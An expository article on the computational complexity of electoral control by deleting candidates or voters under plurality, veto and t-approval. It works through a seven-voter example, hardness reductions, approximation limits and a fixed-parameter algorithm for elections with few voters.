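# Deleting Candidates or Voters under Plurality, Veto and t-Approval: How the Voting Rule Decides the Computational Difficulty

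## Voting rules, deletions and measures of difficulty

Electoral control means changing an election's outcome by altering who stands or who votes, without changing any voter's preferences. The person who does this, called the chair, might remove candidates from the ballot or keep certain voters from taking part. Control is one of the oldest topics in computational social choice, the field that applies computer science to collective decisions. Researchers study how much computation a chair needs to find deletions that work, and the answer depends a great deal on the voting rule. For example, when there are only a few voters, making a candidate win by deleting other candidates is computationally much easier under plurality than under veto, even though the two rules look like mirror images of each other.

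The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) traces the field to three papers by Bartholdi and co-authors. In one of them, "How hard is it to control an election?" (1992), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied constructive control, in which the chair wants a chosen candidate to win. In *Anyone but Him* (2005; journal version 2007), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe added destructive control, in which the chair only wants to stop a chosen candidate from winning. They pointed out that people often care most about keeping a particular person out, and that blocking a victory may be feasible even when choosing the winner is not.

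### A seven-voter election

Four candidates, p, a, b and c, stand in a small election. Seven voters rank them as follows.

| Voter | Ballot, best candidate first |
|---|---|
| 1 | p a b c |
| 2 | p b a c |
| 3 | a b c p |
| 4 | a b p c |
| 5 | a c b p |
| 6 | b p c a |
| 7 | c a p b |

Under plurality, each voter gives one point to her favourite candidate, and the candidate with the most points wins. Under veto, each voter gives one veto to the candidate she ranks last, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Plurality is the t = 1 case of t-approval, in which each voter gives one point to each of her top t candidates. Veto is the t = 1 case of t-veto, in which each voter gives one veto to each of her bottom t candidates.

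| Rule | p | a | b | c | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (points) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | a wins |
| Veto (vetoes) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | a and b tie |
| 2-approval (points) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | a wins |

In *Elections with Few Voters* (2014), Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues treat t-veto with m candidates as another name for (m − t)-approval. With four candidates, 2-veto and 2-approval are therefore the same rule, but they differ once a candidate is deleted. With three candidates left, a voter under 2-approval still supports two, while under 2-veto she vetoes two and supports only her favourite, as under plurality.

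A scoring rule assigns fixed points to each position on the ballot, and its scoring vector lists those points from top to bottom. For four candidates, plurality has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), 2-approval has (1, 1, 0, 0), and veto has (1, 1, 1, 0) if the absence of a veto counts as a point. The Borda rule, which gives one more point for each higher position, has (3, 2, 1, 0). Since deletions change the number of candidates, a rule needs a vector for every possible number. In a pure scoring rule, each vector comes from the next longer one by removing a single entry. All four of these rules are pure, but going from four candidates to three removes a 0 from plurality's vector and a 1 from veto's.

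### What a deletion does to the scores

When the chair deletes a candidate, each voter still ranks the remaining candidates in the same order. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, describe the votes as "masked down" to the remaining candidates. Scores can still change, because a candidate who was just below the cut-off on a ballot may now be above it.

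When b is deleted under plurality, only voter 6 is affected, because only she ranked b first. Her ballot shrinks from b p c a to p c a, so her point passes to p, who now ties with a for the lead at 3 points each, while c has 1. Under veto, only voter 7 ranked b last. Her ballot becomes c a p, so her veto passes to p, who now ties with c for the most vetoes at 3 each, while a has 1. Under 2-approval, four voters had b in their top two. One of their points goes to a, one to p and two to c, for totals of a 6, p 4 and c 4.

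When candidates are deleted, the remaining ones never lose plurality points or vetoes. Under plurality, the chair can therefore help p directly by deleting candidates ranked above p on some ballots. Under veto, the number of vetoes against p can only stay the same or increase, so the chair has to rely on the deletions adding more vetoes to the other candidates.

The effects of deleting several candidates also can't simply be added together. Under plurality, deleting a alone gives p no extra points, because the three voters who ranked a first then vote for b or c. Deleting b alone gives p one extra point, but deleting both gives p two, because voter 4, whose ballot is a b p c, votes for p only when both are gone.

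Deleting a voter has a much simpler effect than deleting a candidate. Her points disappear and nobody else's ballot changes. If the chair removes voter 3, whose ballot is a b c p, the plurality score of a falls from 3 to 2 and the other scores stay the same. If the chair removes several voters, each candidate loses the sum of the points those voters gave.

### The four problems

The input to each problem is the set of candidates, the votes, one distinguished candidate and a budget k, which is the largest number of deletions allowed. The distinguished candidate is called p when the chair wants this candidate to win and d when the chair wants to prevent this candidate from winning.

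- *Constructive control by deleting candidates.* Is there a set of at most k candidates, not including p, whose removal makes p a winner among the survivors?
- *Destructive control by deleting candidates.* Is there a set of at most k candidates, not including d, whose removal leaves d not a winner?
- *Constructive control by deleting voters.* Is there a collection of at most k voters whose removal makes p a winner?
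- *Destructive control by deleting voters.* Is there a collection of at most k voters whose removal leaves d not a winner?

The ban on deleting the distinguished candidate matters only in the destructive case, where the chair could otherwise stop d from winning by deleting d alone, which would make the problem trivial. In the constructive case, the chair wants p to win and so has no reason to delete p.

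Two definitions of "winner" are in use, which differ in how they treat ties. In the nonunique-winner model, constructive control succeeds if p wins, even in a tie, and destructive control succeeds only if d is not among the winners. In the unique-winner model, constructive control succeeds only if p wins alone, and destructive control succeeds if d does not win alone, so a tie is enough. The unique-winner model is therefore stricter for constructive control and more lenient for destructive control. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe follow Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in using the unique-winner model, while Chen and colleagues use the nonunique-winner model.

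Whether ties count as wins can change the answer. Suppose the chair of the seven-voter election uses plurality, favours p and may delete one candidate. Deleting b leaves p tied with a at 3 points, deleting a makes b the winner, and deleting c gives a 4 points. So the chair can make p win only if a tie counts as a win. If the chair may delete two candidates, deleting a and b lets p beat c by 4 to 3. If the chair instead wants to stop a from winning, deleting b is enough in the unique-winner model. In the nonunique-winner model, no number of deletions is enough, because a ties for first if only b is deleted and wins outright after any other permitted set of deletions.

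Under t-approval, once t or fewer candidates remain, every voter approves of all of them, so they all tie. Under 2-approval, for example, deleting b and c leaves p and a with 7 points each. In the nonunique-winner model, a chair who can delete m − t candidates can therefore always make p a winner, so the constructive problem is nontrivial only when fewer deletions are allowed. In the unique-winner model, this tie does not help p, but if t is at least 2 it prevents d from winning alone. The same tie occurs under t-veto, where every voter vetoes each of the last t candidates.

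All these problems assume that the chair knows every vote. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend this seemingly strong assumption in two ways. They note that in a university department, most people do know where everyone stands after long discussions. They also argue that complete knowledge is a special case of any model that allows partial knowledge, so a problem that is hard for a fully informed chair stays hard in the broader model. This second argument doesn't extend to easy problems, because an efficient method that needs all the votes may be useless to a chair who has to guess them.

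Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also introduced the terms "immune", "vulnerable" and "resistant". A voting rule is immune to a type of control if the chair can never succeed by it. If the chair can sometimes succeed, the rule is vulnerable when the control problem is computationally easy and resistant when it is NP-hard. Plurality is not immune to any of the four types, since in the unique-winner model the seven-voter election allows a successful deletion for each.

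### Easy problems and hard ones

The obvious way to find a successful deletion is to try every possible one. With m candidates, there are 2ᵐ⁻¹ possible sets of survivors that include p. For the four candidates above, there are 8 sets, few enough to check by hand. For 41 candidates, there are about 1.1 trillion, and each additional candidate doubles the number.

Computer scientists count a problem as easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. All four deletion problems are in NP under the rules considered here, because a list of deletions can be checked by applying the deletions to the ballots,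 recounting, and seeing who wins.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a familiar example of a problem in NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, given access to the whole friendship network. Checking a proposed group is simple, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying all the groups.

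To show that a new problem is hard, researchers use a reduction, which is a fast algorithm that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If the friendship problem reduces to a control problem, then a fast algorithm for the control problem would also solve the friendship problem. The reduction must go from the known hard problem to the control problem, a direction that is easy to get backwards. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

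A looser kind of reduction, which allows several questions instead of one, shows that destructive control by deleting voters is essentially no harder than the constructive version with ties allowed. Suppose the chair wants to remove at most k voters so that d does not win alone. Under a scoring rule somebody always wins, so this is possible exactly when some other candidate can become a winner, perhaps tied, after at most k removals. The chair can check this by solving the constructive problem for each of the other m − 1 candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues make this argument for control in general. Deleting candidates requires more care, because the deletions that make another candidate win might include d, which the destructive problem forbids.

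No polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-complete problem unless P = NP. Hardly anyone expects P = NP, but as of December 2026 nobody has ruled it out, so every hardness result about control depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP. NP-completeness also concerns the worst case. Computational Complexity notes that P and NP could differ while practical solvers still work well on the instances people care about.

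### Difficulty when there are few voters

An NP-complete problem may still be easy when some part of the input is small. A hiring committee, an example from Chen and colleagues, may have a few members and hundreds of applicants. For such cases it helps to measure running time against a chosen parameter as well as the size of the input, as Cygan, Fomin and colleagues (2016) do in *Parameterized Algorithms*. The parameter here is n, the number of voters.

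A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of voters n if an algorithm solves it in time f(n) times a polynomial in the input size, where f may grow very fast but the polynomial's degree does not depend on n. Deleting voters is FPT because there are only 2ⁿ subsets of voters, and the chair can recount after removing each one that fits the budget. The case of few voters is therefore interesting only for deleting candidates.

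The larger class XP contains the problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm for each fixed n, where the degree of the polynomial may grow with n. An algorithm that tries every way of assigning one of the m candidates to each of the n voters has this kind of running time, since there are mⁿ assignments. Both 2ⁿ × m and mⁿ are polynomial in m once n is fixed, but in practice mⁿ is usually much larger.

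| Voters n | Candidates m | 2ⁿ × m | mⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 800 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 3,200 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 100 | 102,400 | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 200 | 204,800 | about 10²³ |

At a billion steps per second, 102,400 steps take about a tenth of a millisecond and 10²⁰ steps take about 3,000 years. Doubling the number of candidates from 100 to 200 doubles the smaller step count and multiplies the larger one by 1,024. But an FPT algorithm is still too slow when there are many voters. With 60 voters and 100 candidates, 2ⁿ × m also exceeds 10²⁰.

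Sources differ on how favourable it is for a problem to be in XP. *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) counts it as a less favourable but still positive outcome, while Chen and colleagues place XP towards the top of a hierarchy of intractable problems. The table gives both views some support, since a computer can easily perform the million steps needed for three voters, but ten voters already require too many.

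To argue that a problem in XP has no FPT algorithm, researchers show that it is W[1]-hard. They usually reduce from Multi-Colored Clique, a version of the friendship problem. Each point of a network has one of h colours, and the task is to pick one point of each colour so that every two chosen points are connected. The parameter is h, and W[1] consists of the problems that reduce to this one. The reductions must also ensure that the new parameter depends only on the old one, not on the size of the network. A reduction to control must therefore encode a network of any size in an election whose number of voters depends on h alone. Given such a reduction, an FPT algorithm for control would yield one for Multi-Colored Clique, and FPT and W[1] would be equal. Most researchers believe they are not, though this too is unproved.

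The worst case is a para-NP-hard problem, which is NP-hard even when the parameter is a fixed constant. An example is colouring a map so that no two neighbouring countries match, with the number of colours as the parameter, because the problem is NP-complete with just three colours. A para-NP-hard problem is not in XP unless P = NP. A control problem parameterised by the number of voters is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard for some fixed number of voters, perhaps eight or ten, as the number of candidates grows.

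## Deleting candidates to make someone win when there are many voters

When there is no limit on the number of voters, constructive control by deleting candidates is NP-complete under plurality, veto and every other t-approval and t-veto rule. Deleting the leader is not always the best way to help p, even under plurality. In the earlier seven-voter election, deleting the leader a makes b win with 3 points to 2 each for p and c, while deleting b, who has only one first place, lifts p to a tie with a.

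The candidates ranked above p on each ballot are therefore a much better guide to whom to delete than the scores are. We call these candidates the ballot's blockers, because p receives the ballot's point exactly when the chair has deleted all of them.

| Voter | Blockers |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c |
| 4 | a, b |
| 5 | a, b, c |
| 6 | b |
| 7 | a, c |

Suppose the chair can delete two candidates. If the chair deletes a and c, p gains only voter 7's ballot and loses to b by 3 to 4. If the chair deletes a and b instead, p gains the ballots of voters 4 and 6, because the only blocker on ballot 6 is also a blocker on ballot 4. Then p beats c by 4 to 3. The chair does best by finding ballots whose blockers overlap, which is itself a hard problem when there are many candidates and ballots.

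### A hardness proof for plurality

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1992 that plurality is resistant to this type of control. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reduction that makes the role of overlapping blockers explicit. The reduction starts from Minimum k-Union, where the task is to choose r sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible. The number of sets is the k in the problem's name, but we call it r because k already stands for the deletion budget.

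The candidates in the reduction are p, the elements of the sets, and buffer candidates b₁, b₂ and so on. There is one more buffer candidate than there are elements. Let N be the largest number of sets that contain the same element. The voters cast three kinds of ballot.

| Kind of ballot | Number | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Set ballots | one for each set | the members of the set, then p, then everyone else |
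| Buffer ballots | N + r − 1 | b₁, b₂ and the other buffer candidates, then the elements, then p |
| Ballots for p | N | p, then everyone else |

Before any deletions, p has N points and b₁ has N + r − 1. No element has more than N points, because an element can score only on the ballots of sets that contain it. To win alone, p must beat b₁, so it needs at least r more points.

These points can only come from set ballots. Candidate p is last on the buffer ballots, so p gets nothing from them while anyone else remains. The chair gains nothing by deleting b₁, because all of b₁'s points would pass to b₂, then to b₃, and so on. Deleting the whole buffer group takes more deletions than deleting every element, and deleting every element would already make p win. On a set ballot, p gets the point only once the chair has deleted every member of the set. The chair therefore has to delete all the members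 of at least r sets, and choosing the r sets with the smallest union takes the fewest deletions.

Take the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} with r = 2. Element 2 is in two sets and no element is in more, so N = 2. The election has 12 candidates (five elements, six buffer candidates and p) and eight voters, who cast three set ballots, three buffer ballots and two ballots for p.

| Deleted candidates | Points for p | Points for b₁ | Outcome |
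|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | b₁ wins |
| 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | p and b₁ tie |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3 | p wins |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 | p wins |

The chair must delete at least three candidates, and the only three that work are 1, 2 and 3. Deleting 4 and 5 first gains a ballot with as few deletions as possible, but the chair then needs two more deletions to gain the next ballot, rather than the one needed after deleting 1 and 2.

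Two deletions would be enough in this example if a tie counted as a win. Adding one more buffer ballot adapts the reduction to that case, since p then needs r extra points to tie with b₁.

The hardness proof also needs Minimum k-Union itself to be hard, which follows from the friendship problem. Each friendship becomes a set of two people. Four people can have at most six friendships among them, and they have six only if they are all friends with one another. So if the union of six friendships contains only four people, those four are mutual friends. In general, a group of q people has at most q(q − 1)/2 friendships, and it reaches that number only if everyone in it is friends with everyone else.

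To look for 300 mutual friends, one makes each person in the network a candidate and sets r to 44,850 and the deletion budget to 300. Then p can win with 300 deletions exactly when the network contains such a group. A fast algorithm for the chair's problem would therefore also solve the friendship problem.

### Veto and the rest of the family

Under veto, deleting candidates can only add vetoes to those who remain. No single deletion makes p a winner in the seven-voter election. If the chair deletes both a and b, p's vetoes rise from 2 to 3 and c's rise from 3 to 4, so p wins even though it has more vetoes than before.

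In *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, Lin (2010) extended the hardness result from plurality to every t-approval and t-veto rule. Lin adapted the 1992 reduction, starting from Hitting Set, the problem of deciding whether some q elements include at least one member of every set in a collection with e elements in total. The elements become candidates, and the chair may delete e − q candidates. The q elements that remain are meant to form the hitting set.

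For plurality, the reduction puts p under pressure from two directions:

- Some rivals start e − q points ahead of p and gain nothing when the chair deletes elements. Since p gains one point for each deleted element, the chair has to spend the whole budget on elements for p to catch up.
- Other rivals start level with p and also gain one point for each deleted element. They gain a further point for every set that loses all its members, so p can keep up with them only if every set still has a surviving member.

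Lin includes e − q + 1 copies of each rival, so that the chair can't delete all of them.

When t is at least 2, Lin fills the extra approved places on each ballot with t − 1 padding candidates, who stand between the elements and p. As printed, this step has a gap because the same padding candidates appear on every ballot. Deleting one of them moves p into an approved place on e ballots, which gives p more than the e − q points needed to catch the leading rivals. The rivals who started level with p also gain e points, but no more than that if every set has at least two members. So p ties for the win after a single deletion, whether or not the Hitting Set instance has a solution. Lin remarks that the padding candidates need copies as well, but the election contains only one of each.

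The result still holds, because Chen and colleagues give separate reductions for veto and for t-approval and t-veto with every fixed t ≥ 2. They reduce from Multi-Colored Clique, mainly to show that the problem is hard with few voters, but their reductions run in polynomial time, so they also prove NP-hardness.

This second proof, the reduction by Chen and colleagues, matters even more for veto because it provides the explicit proof. Lin lists the ballots of a t-veto election, with veto as the case t = 1, but does not show that the construction works. Chen and colleagues remark that the classical results for veto are easy to derive from those for plurality, but do not give the derivation. *Towards completing the puzzle* (Erdélyi, Neveling and colleagues, 2021) lists candidate deletion as NP-complete for plurality, veto and all the other k-approval and k-veto rules, as a result from earlier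 work.

### Settling for a nearly optimal deletion

NP-completeness only rules out a fast algorithm that always finds the smallest number of deletions (unless P = NP). A chair might accept a solution with a few more deletions than necessary. The approximation ratio of such a solution is its size divided by the size of the best one. Bui and colleagues define the size as one more than the number of deletions, which avoids dividing by zero when p already wins.

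They point out that one simple approximation algorithm is to delete everyone except p. It works under any rule that elects a sole candidate, including plurality, veto and all the other rules in the family. Under veto, the last remaining candidate receives every veto but still wins. With m candidates, this solution deletes at most m and the best one deletes at least 1, so the ratio is never worse than m, which makes this an O(m)-approximation.

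This guarantee is very weak. The algorithm ignores the votes, and knowing that 99 deletions would be enough doesn't help a chair who can delete only 5 candidates. The guarantee does separate constructive control from destructive control, where deleting everyone else would make d win.

For plurality, Bui and colleagues also show that a good approximation is probably out of reach. In their reduction, any successful deletion includes all the members of at least r sets, and the union of those sets is no larger than the deletion itself. A nearly optimal deletion therefore gives a nearly optimal solution to Minimum k-Union. Earlier work shows that no polynomial-time algorithm for that problem achieves a ratio better than order m^(1/4), where m is the number of sets, if a conjecture called Dense versus Random is true. Roughly, the conjecture holds that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network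 from one in which somebody has hidden a small, unusually dense part. (The full version concerns hypergraphs, whose connections can join more than two points.)

With 10,000 sets, m^(1/4) is 10, so even the best efficient algorithm might use around ten times as many deletions as necessary, ignoring constant factors. Bui and colleagues also state the lower bound for plurality as m^(1/4). This bound is not exactly comparable with the O(m) guarantee, because its m is the number of sets in Minimum k-Union, which become ballots in the election, while the m in the guarantee is the number of candidates.

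A weaker limit holds without the conjecture, assuming only that P ≠ NP: the approximation ratio of any efficient algorithm for Minimum k-Union must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of elements. No efficient algorithm can therefore guarantee a solution within, say, twice the optimum. For plurality, a wide gap remains between the ratio the trivial algorithm achieves and the ratios the lower bounds rule out.

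### Small budgets

A chair who can delete only a few candidates has fewer options to check. With 100 candidates and a budget of 3, there are 161,800 possible sets of candidates to delete, and a computer can try them all. A budget of 10 raises the number to about 17.5 trillion. With m candidates and a fixed budget k, the number of sets grows roughly as mᵏ, so the problem is in XP when the parameter is the number of deletions.

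Constructive candidate deletion under plurality is unlikely to have an FPT algorithm, because it is W[1]-hard in the number of deletions. This follows from the reduction from the friendship problem, which has Multi-Colored Clique as a special case. The reduction sets the deletion budget to the size of the group, however large the network is. Multi-Colored Clique is a special case because, once all connections between points of the same colour are removed, any h points that are all connected to one another must have h different colours. Bui and colleagues also note that some of the problems they approximate have no FPT algorithms, citing two papers from 2009.

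The veto reduction by Chen and colleagues doesn't settle the same question for veto, because in it the chair deletes all candidates except p and h² others. But a reduction from Minimum k-Union with a small budget also works for veto. The candidates are p, the elements of the sets, and k + 1 rivals, so that at least one rival always survives. We can assume that k is smaller than the number of elements, since Minimum k-Union is trivial otherwise. Only the bottom of each ballot matters.

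| Kind of ballot | Number | Bottom of the ballot, with last place at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots against p | r | p |
| Element ballots | r for each element | p, the other elements, this element |
| Set ballots | one for each pair of a set and a rival | p, this rival, the members of this set |

At the start, p has r vetoes, every element has at least r, and the rivals have none. To make p win, the chair has to give each surviving rival at least r vetoes. A rival can't receive a veto on a ballot where p is ranked below the rival, because p stays in the election. A rival can therefore gain vetoes only on its own set ballots, and only on those where the chair has deleted every member of the set. So p can win only if the deletions include r complete sets.

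Conversely, suppose the union of some r sets has at most k elements, and the chair deletes exactly those elements. Every rival and every surviving element then has at least r vetoes. Since at least one element remains, no veto from an element ballot moves to p. So p still has r vetoes and at least ties for the win.

With the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, r = 2 and k = 3, this construction has four rivals and 24 voters. Deleting elements 1, 2 and 3 leaves p and each rival with 2 vetoes. Elements 4 and 5 have at least 2 vetoes each, so p is among the winners. With only two deletions, no rival could get more than one veto.

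If the sets are friendships, this reduction gives a second proof that veto is NP-hard and shows that it is also W[1]-hard in the number of deletions. A small budget therefore doesn't distinguish plurality from veto. But both reductions need more voters as the network grows, so they don't settle the case of few voters, where the two rules differ in difficulty.

### When points stay where they are

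Under approval voting, unlike t-approval, each voter approves as many candidates as they like. The candidate with the most approvals wins. More importantly for control, approvals are tied to candidates rather than to positions on the ballot, so deleting a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' approvals.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that this makes the chair's problem easy. To make p the only winner, the chair deletes every other candidate with at least as many approvals as p. Each deletion is necessary because no other deletion can change the comparison between that candidate and p. The method therefore uses the fewest possible deletions, and it only requires counting the approvals and comparing the totals.

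In the seven-voter election, suppose each voter approves of her top two candidates, so the totals start out the same as under 2-approval. If these approvals stay fixed, deleting a and b makes p beat c by 3 to 2. Under 2-approval, the same deletions only produce a tie, because every voter then approves of both p and c.

This contrast depends on voters not changing their approvals of the remaining candidates when a candidate is deleted. Someone who approved only of a would approve of nobody after a's deletion, although in a real election she might well choose another candidate to support. If voters did this, points would again move to other candidates, and the simple method could fail.

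Deletions can change the remaining candidates' scores without making the problem hard. Under the maximin rule, a candidate's score is the smallest number of voters who prefer that candidate to any one opponent, and the highest score wins. Deleting an opponent can raise a candidate's score, yet Chen and colleagues and Erdélyi and colleagues both list constructive candidate deletion under maximin as solvable in polynomial time.

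This is because, under maximin, fixing p's final score determines which candidates the chair must delete. Suppose p is to finish with exactly s points. If fewer than s voters prefer p to some opponent, the chair must delete that opponent. The chair must also delete any remaining candidate with more than s points, since further deletions can never lower a candidate's score, and must repeat this step until no candidate has more than s points. The chair does this for every possible value of s and keeps the smallest set of deletions that works. In the seven-voter election, only three voters prefer p to a, and only three prefer p to b. For p to reach a score of 4, the chair must therefore delete both a and b, after which p beats c by 4 to 3.

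Deleting candidates can't lower a remaining candidate's plurality score either, so the chair must delete every candidate whose score is above p's target. But there may be several ways for p to reach the target. To raise p from 2 points to 3 in the seven-voter election, the chair can delete b and gain voter 6's ballot, or delete a and c and gain voter 7's. Neither set contains the other, and they affect the remaining candidates' scores differently. With many ballots, the number of such sets can grow exponentially, and the Minimum k-Union reduction shows that finding the smallest one is already NP-hard.

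## Plurality with few voters: an efficient algorithm

The hardness proof for plurality needs many voters. Chen and colleagues show that when there are only a few, the chair can efficiently find the smallest successful deletion, even with hundreds of candidates.

### Elections with more candidates than voters

Researchers had rarely studied this case. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may seem unnatural because the typical example of an election is a presidential one, with millions of voters and a few candidates. Besides the hiring committee mentioned earlier, they give two examples of the opposite:

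- A group planning a holiday together rarely has more than a dozen members, but it could choose from everything that travel agents, hotels and airlines offer.
- A meta-search engine sends a query to several search engines and combines their rankings. The search engines are the voters and the web pages are the candidates.

The last example comes from *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001), which combined the top 100 results of seven search engines for 38 general queries. The seven lists contained about 423 different pages per query on average, so there were about 60 times as many candidates as voters. However, a chair would not see the full ballots, because search engines usually return only their first few hundred results.

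In all three examples, somebody usually narrows the field before the vote. The committee might drop applicants with few journal publications, and the holiday group might drop seaside resorts because it wants to hike. Chen and colleagues point out that this lets a crafty participant remove a favourite's rivals. Like Hemaspaandra and colleagues, they note that members of a small group can often predict each other's votes.

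Shortlisting also involves many deletions. Cutting 300 applicants to 10 means deleting 290, so the chair can't just try every deletion of two or three candidates and needs a method that relies on the small number of voters instead.

Some real data sets have few voters and many candidates. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) presents 7,582 elections assembled from sources such as sports results and music charts. One of them has 216 cities as candidates and 12 measures of quality of life as voters. Another 2,422 had an average of about 13 voters and 157 candidates after the researchers removed incomplete rankings. Each of these has American college football teams as candidates and one media outlet's weekly rankings over a season as votes. Since the voters are measures or weeks rather than people, these elections are better evidence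 about combining rankings than about committees.

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) reviews 163 papers and roughly groups their elections by size. One group has at most 50 voters and at least as many candidates, and includes expert panels and search engines. Political elections have at most 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters. With 20 candidates, 524,288 possible sets of survivors include p, and a computer can try them all.

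Under plurality, the difficult elections are therefore those with both many voters and many candidates. Among the groups based on real elections, participatory budgeting comes closest to this. Residents vote on how to spend public money, with up to about 200 projects on the ballot and as many as 100,000 voters. But most of the available data consist of approval ballots, so these aren't plurality elections.

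### The algorithm

Under plurality, the general problem is hard because p may be able to reach the same score in many different ways. But each way gives p the votes of a particular set of voters, and n voters form only 2ⁿ sets. The chair can try every set in turn, which computer scientists call guessing the set, and work out which deletions each would require.

For each guessed set of voters, the chair takes three steps:

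1. Delete every candidate whom at least one voter in the set prefers to p. Everyone in the set then votes for p.
2. Count the points. If a rival of p has more points than the set has voters, delete that rival and count again. Continue until no rival is above this limit.
3. Compare the number of deletions with the budget k. If it is at most k, the chair has found a solution. If not, move on to the next set.

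If all the guesses fail, no deletion within the budget makes p a winner.

The chair has to recount in step 2 because a deleted rival's points pass to other candidates, who may then exceed the limit. The limit applies only to p's rivals. Chen and colleagues write that the chair deletes "all candidates" above it, but p can exceed it too if the deletions give p the vote of someone outside the guessed set, and deleting p would defeat the purpose.

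### Why it works

The method relies on two facts about plurality. The first is that a guess determines exactly which candidates the chair must delete for p to gain the guessed votes, namely all candidates ranked above p on those ballots (the blockers).

Second, further deletions can never lower a survivor's plurality score. A voter whose favourite is r keeps voting for r as long as r remains, no matter who else is deleted. So the chair must also delete any rival whose score already exceeds p's intended final score.

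To prove that the algorithm never misses a solution, suppose that deleting some set D of at most k candidates makes p a winner. Let S be the set of voters who vote for p after that deletion. The chair guesses S at some point. By the first fact, every candidate the chair then deletes in step 1 belongs to D.

Now suppose that everyone deleted so far belongs to D, and that some rival r has more points than S has voters. If r were not in D, deleting the rest of D would leave r with at least as many points as before. But p finishes with exactly as many points as S has voters, so r would beat p, which contradicts the assumption that deleting D makes p a winner. So r must be in D. The same argument applies to each later deletion, so the chair never deletes anyone outside D, and therefore stops after at most k deletions and accepts the guess.

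The algorithm also never accepts a false solution. When the chair accepts a guess, p has at least as many points as there are voters in the set, no rival has more than that number, and the deletions are within the budget. A wrong guess can only make the chair delete more candidates than necessary.

This proof applies to every successful deletion D, including the smallest. So the chair can find a smallest successful deletion by going through all the guesses and keeping the one with the fewest deletions. The algorithm also returns the candidates to delete, as well as whether a solution exists.

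If p has to win alone, the chair can delete rivals at the limit as well as those above it, and the proof works the same way.

The maximin algorithm described earlier also keeps deleting rivals whose scores are too high, but it only has to try p's possible final scores rather than sets of voters. A variant of the plurality method works for destructive control under plurality, but the method fails for veto and for t-approval when t is at least 2.

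### The algorithm on seven voters

In the seven-voter election, suppose the chair may delete one candidate and a tie counts as a win. There are 128 sets of voters to try. One consists of voters 1 and 2, whose ballots are p a b c and p b a c. They already vote for p, so the chair deletes nobody in step 1. Each of p's rivals may have at most 2 points.

| Deleted so far | p | a | b | c | Rival above the limit |
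|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | a |
| a | 2 | – | 3 | 2 | b |
| a, b | 4 | – | – | 3 | c |
| a, b, c | 7 | – | – | – | none |

This guess takes three deletions, so the chair rejects it. By the third row, p leads c by 4 to 3, but c is still above the limit of 2. The guess left out voters 4 and 6, who also vote for p once a and b are deleted. If the budget were two, the chair would find the solution of deleting only a and b by guessing voters 1, 2, 4 and 6. The limit would then be 4, and c could stay.

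Suppose the chair adds voter 6, whose ballot is b p c a, to the original guess. Her only blocker is b, so the chair deletes b in step 1. The limit is now 3. Both p and a have 3 points and c has 1, so no rival is above the limit. The chair accepts the guess, and p ties for the win after one deletion.

No other guess succeeds with this budget. Voters 3, 4, 5 and 7 each have at least two blockers, which rules out the 120 guesses that include any of them. Eight guesses remain, including the successful one. The other seven have a limit of at most 2, so the chair would have to delete both a and b.

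The chair can also skip most of the 128 guesses. Voters 1 and 2 vote for p whatever the chair deletes, so a correct guess must include both. Voters 3 and 5 have the same three blockers, so either both vote for p or neither does. This leaves 16 guesses. In general, the number of guesses depends on the number of different sets of blockers, which may be much smaller than the number of voters if large groups vote alike. With hundreds of candidates, however, nearly every voter may have a different set.

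### How many voters are too many?

For each guess, the chair tracks the highest surviving candidate on every ballot. After deleting that candidate, the chair moves down the ballot to the next survivor. There are n ballots with m names each, so the chair moves down at most m × n times, however many rounds of deletions there are. Since there are 2ⁿ guesses, the whole algorithm takes O(m · n · 2ⁿ) time, which means at most a constant multiple of m × n × 2ⁿ steps.

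Only the number of voters appears in the exponent, so constructive candidate deletion under plurality is FPT in the number of voters. The budget k doesn't affect the bound. The following times are for 300 candidates and a computer that performs a billion steps per second, ignoring the constant.

| Voters | Guesses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | under a millisecond |
| 12 | 4,096 | 15 milliseconds |
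| 20 | about 1 million | 6 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 2.7 hours |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 5 months |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 10¹⁸ years |

The algorithm is therefore practical for a hiring committee, a group of holidaymakers or the 12 measures in the city ranking. It is impractical for 100 voters, which is still a small electorate by most standards. Bui and colleagues also use a parameter value of 100 as their example of when an FPT algorithm may stop being practical. A faster computer would help little, because each additional voter doubles the number of guesses. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more voters in the same time.

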